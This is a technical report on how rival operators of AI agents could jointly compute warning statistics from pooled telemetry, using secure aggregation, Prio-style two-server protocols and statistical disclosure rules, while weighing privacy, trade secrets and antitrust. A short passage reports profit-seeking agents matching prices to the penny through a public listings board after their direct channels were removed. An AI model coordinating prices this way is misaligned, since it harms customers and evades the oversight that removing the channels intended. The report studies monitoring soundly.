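# Pooling telemetry across rival operators: privacy, trade secrets and antitrust law

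## The data rival operators hold and the warning they could compute together

Telemetry is the data a running computer system produces about itself, such as how many requests came in, how many failed, how often it retried and how long each step took. Companies that run AI agents collect a great deal of it. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts as well as answers, by running code, calling other companies' services and messaging other agents. In this report, *operator* covers both the companies that run agents and the companies whose platforms agents act on. Each operator holds telemetry only for its own part of the traffic.

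Pooling telemetry means combining some of those records to compute a figure that no operator could compute alone. Here, that figure is a warning statistic, a number meant to change before a system becomes unstable and early enough for someone to act. But operators are often rivals, their telemetry describes their customers and their business, and competition law limits what rivals may tell one another. This raises the technical question of whether competitors can compute such statistics without disclosing user data or trade secrets, and the legal question of whether antitrust law lets them.

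### What an operator records

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, has drafted one for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still have the status "development", give a fair picture of a typical record. Each entry names the operation, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and, where available, gives the agent's identifier, the conversation, the model, the provider and the amount of text that went in and out. A failed operation also has an error type, such as a timeout. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI Metrics* add each operation's duration in seconds. An operator can count retries by looking for the same operation repeated within a conversation, and can identify its agents' counterparties if it logs where tool calls go. Recording the text of messages is opt-in, so a record can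 omit everything a user wrote and still show who was active, when, and whether each operation succeeded.

Even a large operator has an incomplete view of its own traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It had to examine each call in isolation because it could not reliably link separate requests into one agent's session. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but that is one product, used mostly for software engineering. It could not see agents running on other companies' models.

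Anthropic built a tool called Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, to study usage without having staff read conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A model extracts attributes such as the topic from each conversation in a sample. The system groups similar conversations into clusters and discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model then summarizes each remaining cluster, and a further check removes summaries that contain private information. On 19,476 synthetic transcripts with known topics, the tool recovered the right category 94% of the time. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply a formal guarantee such as differential privacy (calibrated noise with a provable limit on disclosure) to free-text output, so they relied on layered safeguards and testing.

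Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that the tool found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Only the pattern across accounts broke the company's rules, so nobody could have found the violation by reviewing conversations one at a time. The case for pooling is that some patterns may likewise be visible only in the combined data of companies within one system.

Letting outsiders use such data also has a partial precedent. In 2026 three research groups ran studies on roughly 250,000 conversations each, and according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the raw data never left the company's servers. The groups received only cluster descriptions and tallies. But Anthropic chose the groups, which were not competitors, and they studied only one company's users.

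### Why each operator's records can look normal

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "population-scale monitoring gap" for when a company can observe all of its own agents but not the wider pattern they belong to. In its example, many buyers in a marketplace use shopping agents. One seller cuts its price slightly, and the agents all switch to it. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price in turn. The market swings from one seller to another even though each agent's purchase is sensible.

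Agents seem unusually prone to moving together. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents starting a software project independently chose the same name for their code branch. Other agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity flooded it with automated requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models, but still less than among people. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. Once the agents could see running totals of earlier recommendations, they herded far more than humans generally do, and their cascades were less able to self-correct.

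Reid and colleagues propose shared monitoring that aggregates data across participants. The research-paper edition of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such aggregation as at an early stage in open settings, where no platform sits between the agents. The leading AI developers already exchange some safety information, but the categories in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* are vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, not operating telemetry.

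### Five operators and three warning statistics

Suppose that five operators each count the agent tasks that fail in an hour, and that each operator's count varies in proportion to its size and independently of the others. The counts and normal fluctuations below are invented.

| Operator | Failed tasks in the hour (thousands) | Normal fluctuation, as a standard deviation (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
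| A | 40 | 3.9 |
| B | 25 | 2.4 |
| C | 15 | 1.5 |
| D | 12 | 1.2 |
| E | 8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 100 | 5.0 |

The *variance of the total* is the average squared distance between the hourly total and its mean. It equals the square of the standard deviation, which here is 25 in units of thousands squared. The *lag-1 autocorrelation* measures how closely each hour's total resembles the one before, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the example it is normally 0.8, so after an hour that is 10 thousand above the mean, the next is on average 8 thousand above, and the one after that 6.4 thousand. The *correlation between operators* compares two operators' counts in the same hour. It is 1 if they rise and fall in step, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. In practice, analysts remove slow trends, then recompute the statistics over a moving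 window, as *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* did for plankton with windows of 10 to 20 years.

Variance and autocorrelation may rise before instability because of what researchers call critical slowing down. As a system nears a tipping point it recovers more slowly from each disturbance, so disturbances last longer and pile up on one another. A simple model makes the link exact. Let each hour's deviation from the mean be φ times the previous hour's deviation plus a fresh random shock. Then φ is the lag-1 autocorrelation, and

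variance of the total = variance of the shocks ÷ (1 − φ²).

If φ is 0.8 and the total's standard deviation is 5 thousand, the hourly shocks have a standard deviation of 3 thousand. If recovery then weakens until φ is 0.9, with the shocks unchanged, the total's standard deviation rises to 6.9 thousand, and a disturbance takes between six and seven hours to fade by half instead of about three. An alarm set on the average would not go off, because the average is still 100 thousand failures an hour.

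Correlation may rise for a related reason. When the parts of a system recover slowly, each retains more of the effect of shared shocks, so neighbouring parts become more alike. *Percolation-based precursors of transitions in extended systems* treats growing correlation between parts as a general feature of systems near at least some kinds of transition. Agents might also become correlated just because they react to the same signal.

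Correlation is where a single operator's view fails most completely. Suppose the correlation between every pair of operators goes from 0 to 0.5 while each operator's own fluctuations stay exactly as they are in the table. The total's standard deviation rises from 5 thousand to 7.7 thousand. Nothing in the records of A, B, C, D or E, taken separately, has changed. Yet the operators need not compare their series pair by pair to detect it. Write sᵢ for operator i's own standard deviation. A weighted average of the correlations is then

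(variance of the total − Σsᵢ²) ÷ ((Σsᵢ)² − Σsᵢ²),

and everything in that expression comes from sums across the five operators. That matters because sums are the easiest thing to compute privately.

A partial view can also delay a warning. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, model an observer whose data mix the weakening part of a system with unrelated, stable fluctuations. In their model, the variance of the weakening part grows in inverse proportion to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. An operator who observed only that part would see the variance rise by half once the distance had shrunk to 44% of its starting value. If that part initially made up a tenth of the variance in the operator's data, the operator would see the same rise only when about 3% of the distance was left. Pooling helps to the extent that the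 unrelated fluctuations are independent across operators and partly cancel in the total.

A total is not always the right thing to watch, though. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) makes the general point that autocorrelation gives warning only if the observed quantity strongly reflects the part of the system that is losing stability. If failures swung between A and B, as the shoppers swing between sellers, the two counts could cancel and leave the total flat. The correlation between A and B would then turn sharply negative, so a rule that flagged only increases would miss the change.

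### How far to trust the warnings

Researchers dispute how reliable these statistics are. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examines honey bee colonies, for which mathematical models predict critical slowing down before collapse. In simulations, detecting it took longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. The expected trends appeared in temperature records from real hives, but they barely distinguished the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature did slightly better than variance or autocorrelation. For salt marshes in the Netherlands, *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* reports field data showing a significant rise in variance and in correlation between neighbouring patches at one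 site, but no significant trend at the other.

False alarms are also possible, because variance and autocorrelation can both increase when the nature of outside disturbances changes, even if the system itself is no weaker. Some failures give no warning of this kind because, as Proverbio and colleagues explain, theory predicts slowing down when conditions change gradually, not when a sudden shock hits. A faulty model update that reached millions of agents at once would be more like a shock. Agents also drift as they interact, which makes a fixed baseline useless, according to *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026).

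The statistics might do better on agent traffic than they did in the tests on bees and marshes, because operators can sample traffic far more densely than an ecologist can sample a marsh. For now, the statistics are a reason to investigate rather than a forecast, and operators should not give up much confidentiality to obtain them.

### What pooling puts at risk

Even a bare count can compromise users' privacy. If one customer causes most of E's 8,000 failures, E's hourly counts show when that customer's agents are running.

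Trade secrets are a separate matter. A rival who guesses that 2% of A's tasks fail can infer from the figure of 40 thousand that A handles about 2 million tasks an hour, and can then track A's growth. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies face competitive pressure to withhold usage data, even when releasing it would serve the public, because the data could reveal their user bases. Anthropic says its tool must also prevent the exposure of an organisation's non-public activity, but it classes this harm as a problem of commercial confidentiality rather than personal privacy.

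Competition can suffer even when every firm is content to share. Suppose A to E exchange their hourly counts and no user is identifiable in them. Each operator now knows which of its rivals are struggling, and an operator whose rivals cannot take on new customers has less reason to keep its own prices low. Customers then pay more, though they were not party to the agreement. Antitrust lawyers call data competitively sensitive if it would help rivals predict or match one another's prices, output, costs or plans. Rivals may be able to match prices without even talking. When Anthropic set between three and eight profit-seeking agents to sell the same goods and removed their direct communication channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Those agents could see prices, however, and failure counts are a much weaker guide to a rival's plans.

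### Input leakage and output leakage

Confidential information can escape at two points. *Input leakage* is what a participant or a server learns during the computation about the figure an operator contributes. If B, C, D and E email their counts to an analyst at A, who adds them up, A learns all four figures, even if the group publishes only the total of 100 thousand.

*Output leakage* is what anyone can infer about a contribution from the published result. Anthropic gives an example from its own tool, which suppresses categories that are too small. If a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with "low" user frustration and 29% with "medium", a reader can work out by subtraction that the one remaining conversation was "high".

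Input leakage and output leakage need different tools. Secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic methods for adding figures without revealing them, limits input leakage but not output leakage, because the total is unchanged. Differential privacy limits output leakage by adding noise to the result, but if a central party adds the noise at the end, that party has already seen every input. *An Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Telemetry Scheme* (Odoh, 2025) describes a design in which each device randomises its own record before sending it through a relay that cannot read it. This limits both kinds of leakage but adds noise to every contribution. Neither cryptography nor noise settles the competition question, because all five operators may still learn how strained their market is from a total that exposes none of them individually.

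## Secure aggregation: adding figures that nobody reveals

Operators A to E can learn their total of 100 thousand failed tasks without sending their counts to an analyst at A or to anyone else. Secure multiparty computation is the branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. In principle it can handle any calculation, but addition takes so much less work than other operations that secure aggregation uses its own simpler methods. Each operator either splits its count into random-looking pieces or hides it by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total.

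### Splitting a count into shares

The simplest method is additive secret sharing. All arithmetic is modulo an agreed number, here 1,000, so results wrap round like the hours on a clock. For example, 999 + 2 gives 1, and 40 − 713 gives 327. Suppose that two organisations run one server each, X and Y, and do not share data with each other. With counts in thousands, the steps are as follows.

1. Each operator picks a random number from 0 to 999 and sends it to X.
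2. It subtracts that number from its count, modulo 1,000, and sends the answer to Y.
3. X adds up the five numbers it has received, and Y does the same.
4. X and Y publish their subtotals, which anyone can add together.

| Operator | Count | Share sent to X | Share sent to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 713 | 327 |
| B | 25 | 208 | 817 |
| C | 15 | 951 | 64 |
| D | 12 | 466 | 546 |
| E | 8 | 89 | 919 |
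| Sum modulo 1,000 | 100 | 427 | 673 |

The two subtotals add up to 1,100, which is 100 modulo 1,000.

X holds the number 713 from A. Every count from 0 to 999 is consistent with that number, because each would mean a different share at Y, and A was equally likely to pick any share. X therefore learns nothing about A's count, however much computing power it has. Without the wrapping, A might send Y an ordinary difference such as −990, and Y could tell that A's count was at most 9. The modulus must also be larger than any total the group might see. With the modulus of 1,000 used here, a true total of 1,040 thousand would come out as 40 thousand. A real system would count individual failures and use a far larger modulus, which adds almost no overhead.

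The operators can also add their counts without servers. Each splits its count into five shares, keeps one and sends one to each of its four rivals. Each then adds the five shares it holds and announces the subtotal. This takes 20 private messages an hour. All four rivals would have to combine their shares to expose A's count, but together they could also find it by subtracting their own counts from the total, which no method of adding five numbers can prevent.

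The drawback is that a single crash can force the group to start again. If E hands out its shares and crashes before announcing its subtotal, nobody else can supply the missing figure. Threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir devised in 1979, avoids this by splitting a number so that, for example, any three of five shares are enough to recover it. The owner of the number draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each participant one point on the curve. Any three participants can work out the parabola from their points and so find the number, but two participants can't rule out any value.

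### Masks that cancel in the sum

A second family of protocols needs only one server. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues described the best-known version in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). They designed it for phones that jointly train a model, but it works equally well for operators.

Each pair of operators agrees on a secret key through a standard key exchange, and both generate the same random number, or mask, from it, so they never send the mask itself. The operator that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its count, and the other subtracts it. If A's masks with B, C, D and E are 310, 845, 92 and 577, A sends the server 40 + 1,824, which is 864 modulo 1,000. With suitable masks for the other pairs, B sends 10, C sends 451, D sends 514 and E sends 261. The five numbers add up to 2,100, or 100 modulo 1,000. The original counts give the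 same result because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

If E exchanges keys but then fails to report, the four remaining numbers add up to 839 instead of 92, because nothing cancels the masks that A, B, C and D share with E. Bonawitz and colleagues prepare for this by having each operator split its secret key with threshold secret sharing and give every other operator a share before anyone sends a count. The server then collects enough shares from the remaining operators to rebuild E's key and regenerate its four masks. These add up to 747, and subtracting that from 839 gives 92, the correct total for A to D.

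If E was merely slow and its 261 arrives after this repair, the server can add back the 747 and recover E's count of 8. To prevent this, each operator also adds a private mask, known only to itself, and splits that mask's seed among the others too. The survivors release their shares of the private seed for an operator that reported, or their shares of the key for one that is missing. They never release both for the same operator, so a late count stays hidden. A dishonest server might still try to obtain both by telling some operators that E had reported and others that it had not. A stronger version of the protocol prevents this by adding a round in which the operators sign a common list of who took part.

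The group must choose how many shares it takes to rebuild a secret. With a threshold of three, the computation survives two absences, but the server and any three operators could together unmask the remaining two. A threshold of four allows only one absence, but as long as the server follows the protocol, exposing A's count would take the server and all four rivals, who could work it out together anyway. Four looks like the better choice for five competitors.

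### Two servers that check what they add

*Prio* (Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh, 2017) uses the two-server arithmetic in the table above, though it also allows more servers. It adds a proof, also split into shares, that each hidden figure lies within an agreed range. Each participant sends one message and can then disconnect. Participants exchange no keys with one another, and if one never reports, both servers leave it out.

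The privacy of this design depends on the servers not sharing their data with each other. According to *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification that includes a modern version of Prio, one honest server is enough to keep every individual figure hidden. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) rates Prio more cautiously, as secure only against servers that follow the protocol while trying to learn what they can. Either way, if the two servers combine their data, they can read all five counts without any operator taking part or knowing.

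That makes the choice of who runs them important among rivals. If A ran X and B ran Y, the two companies could read the counts of C, D and E every hour. *Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on single-server protocols partly because a data collector finds it hard to identify a second organisation that verifiably does not collude with it. But *Piquantε* (Keller, Imola and colleagues, 2025) points to Divvi Up, a service run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, as existing infrastructure for an independent server.

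| Design | Who must collude to expose A's count | What happens if E fails partway |
|---|---|---|
| Shares exchanged among the five operators | B, C, D and E | The group starts again without E |
| Pairwise masks with a threshold of four and a server that follows the protocol | The server, B, C, D and E | The survivors help remove E's masks |
| Two servers | The two servers | The total omits E if its shares have not arrived |

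### Which warning statistics are sums

If the group is willing to publish the hourly total, it needs no further cryptography to get two of the three warning statistics, variance and lag-1 autocorrelation. Anyone with the series of totals can compute both in a spreadsheet.

The average correlation between operators takes two additional sums. Each operator works out the standard deviation of its own series, sᵢ, and submits both sᵢ and sᵢ² to the secure sum. Using the rounded figures for A to E, the group would learn that the standard deviations add up to 9.8 and their squares to 25.3. If the total's own standard deviation has risen to 7.7, its variance is 59.3, and the earlier formula for the average correlation gives

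(59.3 − 25.3) ÷ (9.8² − 25.3) ≈ 0.48.

The true value in that scenario is 0.5, and the gap is due to rounding. Nobody has seen another operator's series, or even its standard deviation.

Secure aggregation can compute any statistic that comes from adding up values each participant can work out alone. Barnes and colleagues list means, standard deviations, histograms, estimates of medians and other quantiles, and linear regression. To build a histogram of delays, each operator would count how many of its tasks took under a second, from one to two seconds, and so on, and submit the row of counts. The summed row would show how delays are distributed across all five operators, and the group could read an approximate median from it.

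The hourly total is itself market information, however, and the operators may not want to publish it. They might prefer to reveal only the variance, or only whether the variance has crossed a line. Addition is then no longer enough. Let X and Y now stand for the two servers' subtotals in a given hour. The variance requires the square of the total, which is

(X + Y)² = X² + 2XY + Y².

Each server can square its own subtotal, but the middle term of the expanded square depends on both subtotals. A server that learned the other's subtotal could compute the total. Pairwise masks do not solve this problem, because with them a single server sees every hourly total unmasked.

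Correlating particular operators' figures raises the same difficulty. To spot failures that shift back and forth between A and B, the group must multiply A's deviation from its mean by B's deviation from its mean for each hour, which neither company can do alone.

Some preparatory work remains easy. Removing a slow trend by subtracting a moving average involves only addition and multiplication by known numbers, so each server can do it on its own shares without exchanging messages.

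### Multiplying and comparing hidden numbers

Suppose that in one hour A's count is 3 thousand above its mean and B's is 2 thousand above. The servers hold shares of both deviations and must compute shares of their product, 6. The standard technique, which Donald Beaver introduced in 1991, prepares a multiplication of random numbers beforehand and then adapts it. The servers begin with shares of a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. Let a be 417 and b be 862, so that c is 454 modulo 1,000. Neither server has access to a, b or c itself.

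Write x for A's deviation and y for B's.

1. The servers compute shares of x − a and y − b, then exchange them. Both now know that x − a is 586 and y − b is 140. Because a and b are random and the servers never reuse them, these two numbers say nothing about x and y.
2. The product they want can be rewritten as xy = (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + c, which here is 586 × 140 + 586b + 140a + c.
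3. Each server multiplies its share of b by 586 and its share of a by 140, and adds its share of c. One of them also adds 586 × 140.

The servers' results are now shares of xy. As a check, the four terms are 40, 132, 380 and 454 modulo 1,000, and their sum is 1,006, which reduces to 6. A negative deviation also works, with −3 written as 997.

Each multiplication uses up one triple and requires each server to send two numbers to the other. Independent multiplications can share a message, so a hundred of them take about as many trips across the network as one. Multiplying the result again requires another exchange. Producing the triples takes the most work. The servers can generate them jointly, using more computationally intensive cryptography, or obtain them from a dealer that sees no data but must not collude with either server. Since triples do not depend on the counts, the servers can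 stockpile them overnight. Keller and colleagues likewise move work that does not depend on the data into an offline phase. They also attach a shared authentication code to every shared number, so a server that alters its shares gets caught. This doubles the data each server holds.

Comparing hidden numbers takes more work than multiplying them. A share doesn't reveal whether the hidden number is above or below a threshold, so the servers typically have to work through the number's binary digits, and some of the multiplications involved depend on the results of others. Keller and colleagues describe each comparison as requiring heavy computation and several rounds of messages, which is why sorting a large hidden dataset is so slow.

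An hourly alarm needs very little of this. Say the operators want to know whether the variance of the last 24 totals is above 40, in thousands squared, and nothing else. Division is also costly on hidden numbers, but they can avoid it. If T is an hour's total, then

24 × (sum of T²) − (sum of T)² = 576 × variance.

The servers therefore only have to test whether the left-hand side is above 576 × 40, or 23,040. That takes 25 multiplications and one comparison. Correlating all ten pairs of operators over the same day would take 240 products, which the servers can again compute in parallel.

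### Five companies and a million phones

Much of the research on secure aggregation is about phones, so it focuses on coping with sudden disconnections, slow uplinks and what can be millions of participants. If every pair of participants has to agree on a mask, five operators need ten masks, while 3,000 phones need about 4.5 million. Newer protocols avoid this growth by having each phone share masks with only a few others. Keller and colleagues consider general multiparty computation among millions of user devices entirely impractical because of network delays, synchronisation and dropouts. In their two-server design, each device uploads its shares once and the servers do the remaining computation.

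Companies can reasonably use protocols with ten or twenty rounds of communication, which would be impractical for phones. They have permanent servers and fast connections, they know who the other participants are, and they can sign contracts that penalise an operator for failing to report.

Having only five operators does, however, make dropouts more disruptive. Losing one phone in a million does not noticeably change a total, but if A goes missing, the total drops from 100 thousand to 60 thousand, a fall of eight times its normal standard deviation. Dropout recovery allows the sum to be computed, but the variance of the warning statistic would still jump for reasons unrelated to the agents. The group would have to announce who reported each hour, and either discard incomplete hours or keep a separate baseline for each combination of operators.

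Recent measurements suggest that computing power will not be the obstacle. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou of JPMorgan compared their two-server system, TAPAS, with Prio on a task involving 100 clients, each holding a list of 262,144 numbers. Sedimo and colleagues at the University of Vermont combined a pairwise-masking protocol with differential privacy to answer thousands of census queries.

| System | Task | Time |
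|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 100 clients with 262,144 numbers each | 0.8 s for client work, 10.2 s and 0.5 s on the two servers |
| Prio | The same | 73.4 s for client work, 15.0 s and 16.7 s on the two servers |
| Distributed HDMM | Census queries, 100 clients | 2.8 s in total, or 2.9 s with protection against participants who break the rules |
| Distributed HDMM | Census queries, 3,000 clients | 8.3 s in total, or 41.8 s with that protection |
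| Piquantε | Five quantiles of 1 million records | Under a minute |

These results were measured under favourable conditions. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou measured computing time on a single 36-processor machine, and the 93-fold speedup over Prio that they highlight applies only to the client's work. On the busier server the improvement is about a third. Sedimo and colleagues simulated all their clients on one computer and placed no limits on the network in the runs shown here. Even so, the tasks were far larger than an hourly count. The TAPAS test added up 26 million numbers, whereas five operators each submitting a hundred-band histogram of delays would contribute 500 in total.

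The traffic for each client is small too. In the Distributed HDMM tests, each client sent and received between 348 and 449 kilobytes, mostly because it was answering so many queries at once. At 3,000 clients the server had to handle more than a gigabyte, so its connection would become the bottleneck well before any client's.

Piquantε is the best guide to how much computation comparisons take. Finding five quantiles among a million records takes roughly three million comparisons, by Keller and colleagues' formula. Piquantε does this in under a minute, partly by publishing some noisy intermediate results, which lets the servers skip their most computationally demanding steps. An alarm that needs one comparison an hour would take far less computation.

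Two features of TAPAS matter more to rivals than its speed. In some earlier two-server systems, a server could stop the computation by claiming that a check had failed, and nobody could prove whether the server or a participant was at fault. TAPAS makes participants and servers sign what they send, so an interruption after the servers have started exchanging messages leaves evidence of who caused it. It also gives nearly all the work to one server, so an ordinary laptop is enough for the other. That should make it easier to find a university or non-profit willing to run the second server.

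### How long the operators would wait

For a handful of numbers, nearly all the delay comes from messages crossing the network. Sedimo and colleagues use a latency of 100 milliseconds to represent realistic conditions. The total delay then depends on how many messages must be sent one after another. The counts below are estimates based on each protocol's structure.

| Protocol | Successive messages | Delay |
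|---|---|---|
| Shares exchanged among the five operators | 2 | 0.2 s |
| Two servers, with a range check | About 4 | 0.4 s |
| Pairwise masks with dropout recovery | 7 | 0.7 s |
| Hidden alarm computed by two servers | 10 to 20 | 1 to 2 s |

With pairwise masks, the first four messages only set up keys and can travel before the hour ends, so the wait afterwards is about 0.3 seconds. None of these delays matters for a statistic that the group updates every hour or every minute. At one update a second, a hidden alarm would lag slightly behind events, and the servers would have to start on each second's figures before finishing the previous second's.

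Waiting for the slowest operator is likely to take far longer. Each company has to finalize its figures for the hour, and some failures may reach its logs several minutes late. The group needs a deadline, after which it proceeds without any missing operators.

The length of the window matters even more. A variance over 24 hourly totals covers a full day, so a change that began an hour ago has barely affected it. With counts every minute, 24 totals cover 24 minutes. Counting more often would therefore speed up a warning much more than a faster protocol could, but each additional total the group publishes gives outsiders more to analyse.

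### The IETF's protocols

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is turning the two-server approach into a common protocol. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (DAP; Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how participants, servers and the recipient of the result communicate. A companion document, Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions (VDAF), defines the cryptography. Its general-purpose scheme, Prio3, is a faster descendant of Prio.

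DAP requires exactly two aggregating servers, a Leader and a Helper. A participant encrypts one share for each and sends both to the Leader, which passes on the Helper's share without being able to read it. The servers check the hidden figures, add up their shares and send encrypted subtotals to a Collector, which combines them. Geoghegan and colleagues give hourly collection as an example. The servers must release each batch only once and refuse any reports for it that arrive afterwards. Otherwise the group might publish a total of 92 thousand failures for A to D, then 100 thousand once E's report arrived, revealing that E had 8 thousand.

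Neither document is finished. The latest revision of DAP, the twentieth, dates from 21 October 2026. The working group has reached consensus on it, but the authors still have to revise it to address an issue from the group's final review. The group originally planned to submit it for approval in December 2023. The August 2026 draft of VDAF has the consensus of the Crypto Forum Research Group, part of the IETF's sister organisation for research, and is on course to become an informational document rather than a standard. Software built for one draft may not work with the next. The October revision of DAP, for instance, added a field to one type of query and changed the protocol's version tag.

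DAP is also a poor fit for five companies. It is meant for large numbers of participants, and Geoghegan and colleagues say that reasonable privacy depends on having them. A batch must contain a minimum number of reports, but an operator could meet any minimum by splitting its hourly count into thousands of reports, which would add no privacy. If every agent session sent its own report instead, the Leader could estimate each company's traffic by counting its reports, unless the operators added dummy reports or sent everything through an anonymising proxy.

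If the total is published, these are configuration problems, and five operators could adopt the cryptography in VDAF without the rest of DAP. But Prio3 only adds, so operators that wanted to publish a yes-or-no alarm and keep the total secret would need general-purpose multiparty computation software, with Beaver triples and comparisons. They would also have to agree on its details themselves.

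## What a published total reveals about its contributors

Secure aggregation does not limit what can be deduced from its output, and the standard definition of security does not require it to. Under that definition, a participant learns only the result and anything it can deduce from the result and its own input. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) points out that the definition does not restrict which function the group may compute. A protocol can therefore meet this definition and still reveal a participant's contribution.

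### Subtraction, coalitions and departures

If only A and B pool their counts of failed tasks and the total is 65 thousand, B can subtract its own 25 thousand and learn that A had 40 thousand. If all five operators pool their counts, B can work out only the combined count of its four rivals, which is an upper bound on A's. The bound tightens as other operators share their figures with B.

| Who subtracts | Amount left (thousands) | Excess over A's true count of 40 |
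|---|---|---|
| B | 75 | 88% |
| B and C | 60 | 50% |
| B, C and D | 48 | 20% |
| B, C, D and E | 40 | 0% |

Baccarini and colleagues measure such leakage in bits, where losing one bit means roughly that the attacker's uncertainty about the target's input halves. The loss depends on n, the number of contributors other than the target, the attacker and anyone working with the attacker. If all inputs are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the target loses ½ log₂((n + 1) ÷ n) bits. For five such operators, one of them the attacker, n is 3 and the loss is 0.21 bits. The researchers studied average salaries because of surveys of the gender pay gap in Boston, whose designers had recommended at least five contributors. With salary data, five uninvolved contributors kept the loss under 5% of the initial uncertainty, and 24 kept it to 1%.

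When operators differ greatly in size, a published total protects the small ones better than the large ones. Suppose B knows what is normal for each rival and wants to know how A did in a particular hour. Before B sees the total, its uncertainty about A's count is A's normal fluctuation, a standard deviation of 3.9 thousand. Seeing the total reduces this to 1.8 thousand, because the fluctuations of C, D and E are too small to hide A's. B therefore learns 1.1 bits about A's count, five times the figure for operators of equal size. It learns only 0.02 bits about E's, because A's fluctuations are much larger than E's.

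When an operator joins or leaves, the difference between the totals before and after can reveal its count, as it can when a report arrives late. The difference is exact only if no other operator's count has changed, so normal hourly changes partly hide the figure. If E leaves, the total falls by about 8 thousand, but it typically moves by about 3 thousand from one hour to the next. An observer who averages the totals for a month before and a month after E leaves could still estimate E's usual count to within about 0.8 thousand, provided nothing else had changed. E cannot prevent this, because the other operators produce the later totals without it.

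Readers can also use subtraction within a single release. Suppose the group publishes total failures and a breakdown by type of error, but withholds one type because only D reported any. Readers can recover the missing figure by subtracting the other types from the total, unless the group withholds a second type as well. Statisticians call withholding the second type secondary suppression.

### The tests statistical offices use

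National statistical offices face the same problem when they publish the turnover of an industry with only a few firms. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the STACE project's *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, describes three common tests.

The *minimum frequency rule* requires a total to have at least a set number of contributors, usually three, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. An office may raise the minimum if it thinks a coalition is realistic, but it usually cannot know how large a coalition to expect.

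The *dominance rule* blocks publication if the largest one or two contributors account for more than a set percentage of the total. A limit on the largest contributor alone is not enough. In the handbook's example, two firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. Both are well below a 90% limit, but the second firm can subtract its own figure from the total and learn that the first contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the true figure.

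The *p% rule* tests for that subtraction directly. Let X be the total, and x₁ and x₂ the largest and second-largest contributions. The total is unsafe if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁.

The left-hand side is the second-largest firm's error when it estimates x₁ as X − x₂. No other single contributor can estimate any firm's figure with as small a percentage error. For the five operators the error is 100 − 40 − 25, or 35 thousand, which is 88% of A's count, so the total passes easily. Three firms with counts of 60, 35 and 5 thousand also total 100 thousand and satisfy the minimum frequency rule. But the second firm can work out that the largest firm's count is at most 65 thousand, an error of about 8%. This total fails if p is 10 and passes if p is 5.

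The handbook says offices must keep p secret. If the second firm knows that p is 5 and sees the total published, it also knows that 65 thousand is at least 5% too high. The largest firm therefore has at most 61.9 thousand, and the error in the second firm's estimate shrinks to about 3%. Competitors who design their own pool would normally agree on p together, so each would know it. They could instead let an outside body set p, or choose one high enough to leave a margin of protection even when it is known.

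Secure aggregation also makes these tests harder to run, because a statistical office runs them by looking at the individual contributions, which nobody can see here. The two servers would have to find the two largest contributions while keeping every value hidden, and reveal only whether the total passes. With five operators, that takes fewer than ten comparisons of hidden values an hour, which is practical. If a total were withheld, everyone would still learn that one operator had dominated that hour.

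### Outside knowledge and long series

B's upper bound of 75 thousand for A applies if B knows nothing about C, D and E. If B can estimate their combined 35 thousand to within 20%, it can place A between 33 and 47 thousand, which cuts its maximum error from 88% to 18%. Statistical offices allow for such prior knowledge with an extension called the (p,q) rule, where q is the percentage error in the second-largest firm's estimate of the smaller firms' combined contribution. The total is unsafe if the smaller contributions add up to less than p ÷ q times the largest. With p and q both at 20, the five operators' total fails because the smaller contributions add up to 35 thousand, less than A's 40 thousand.

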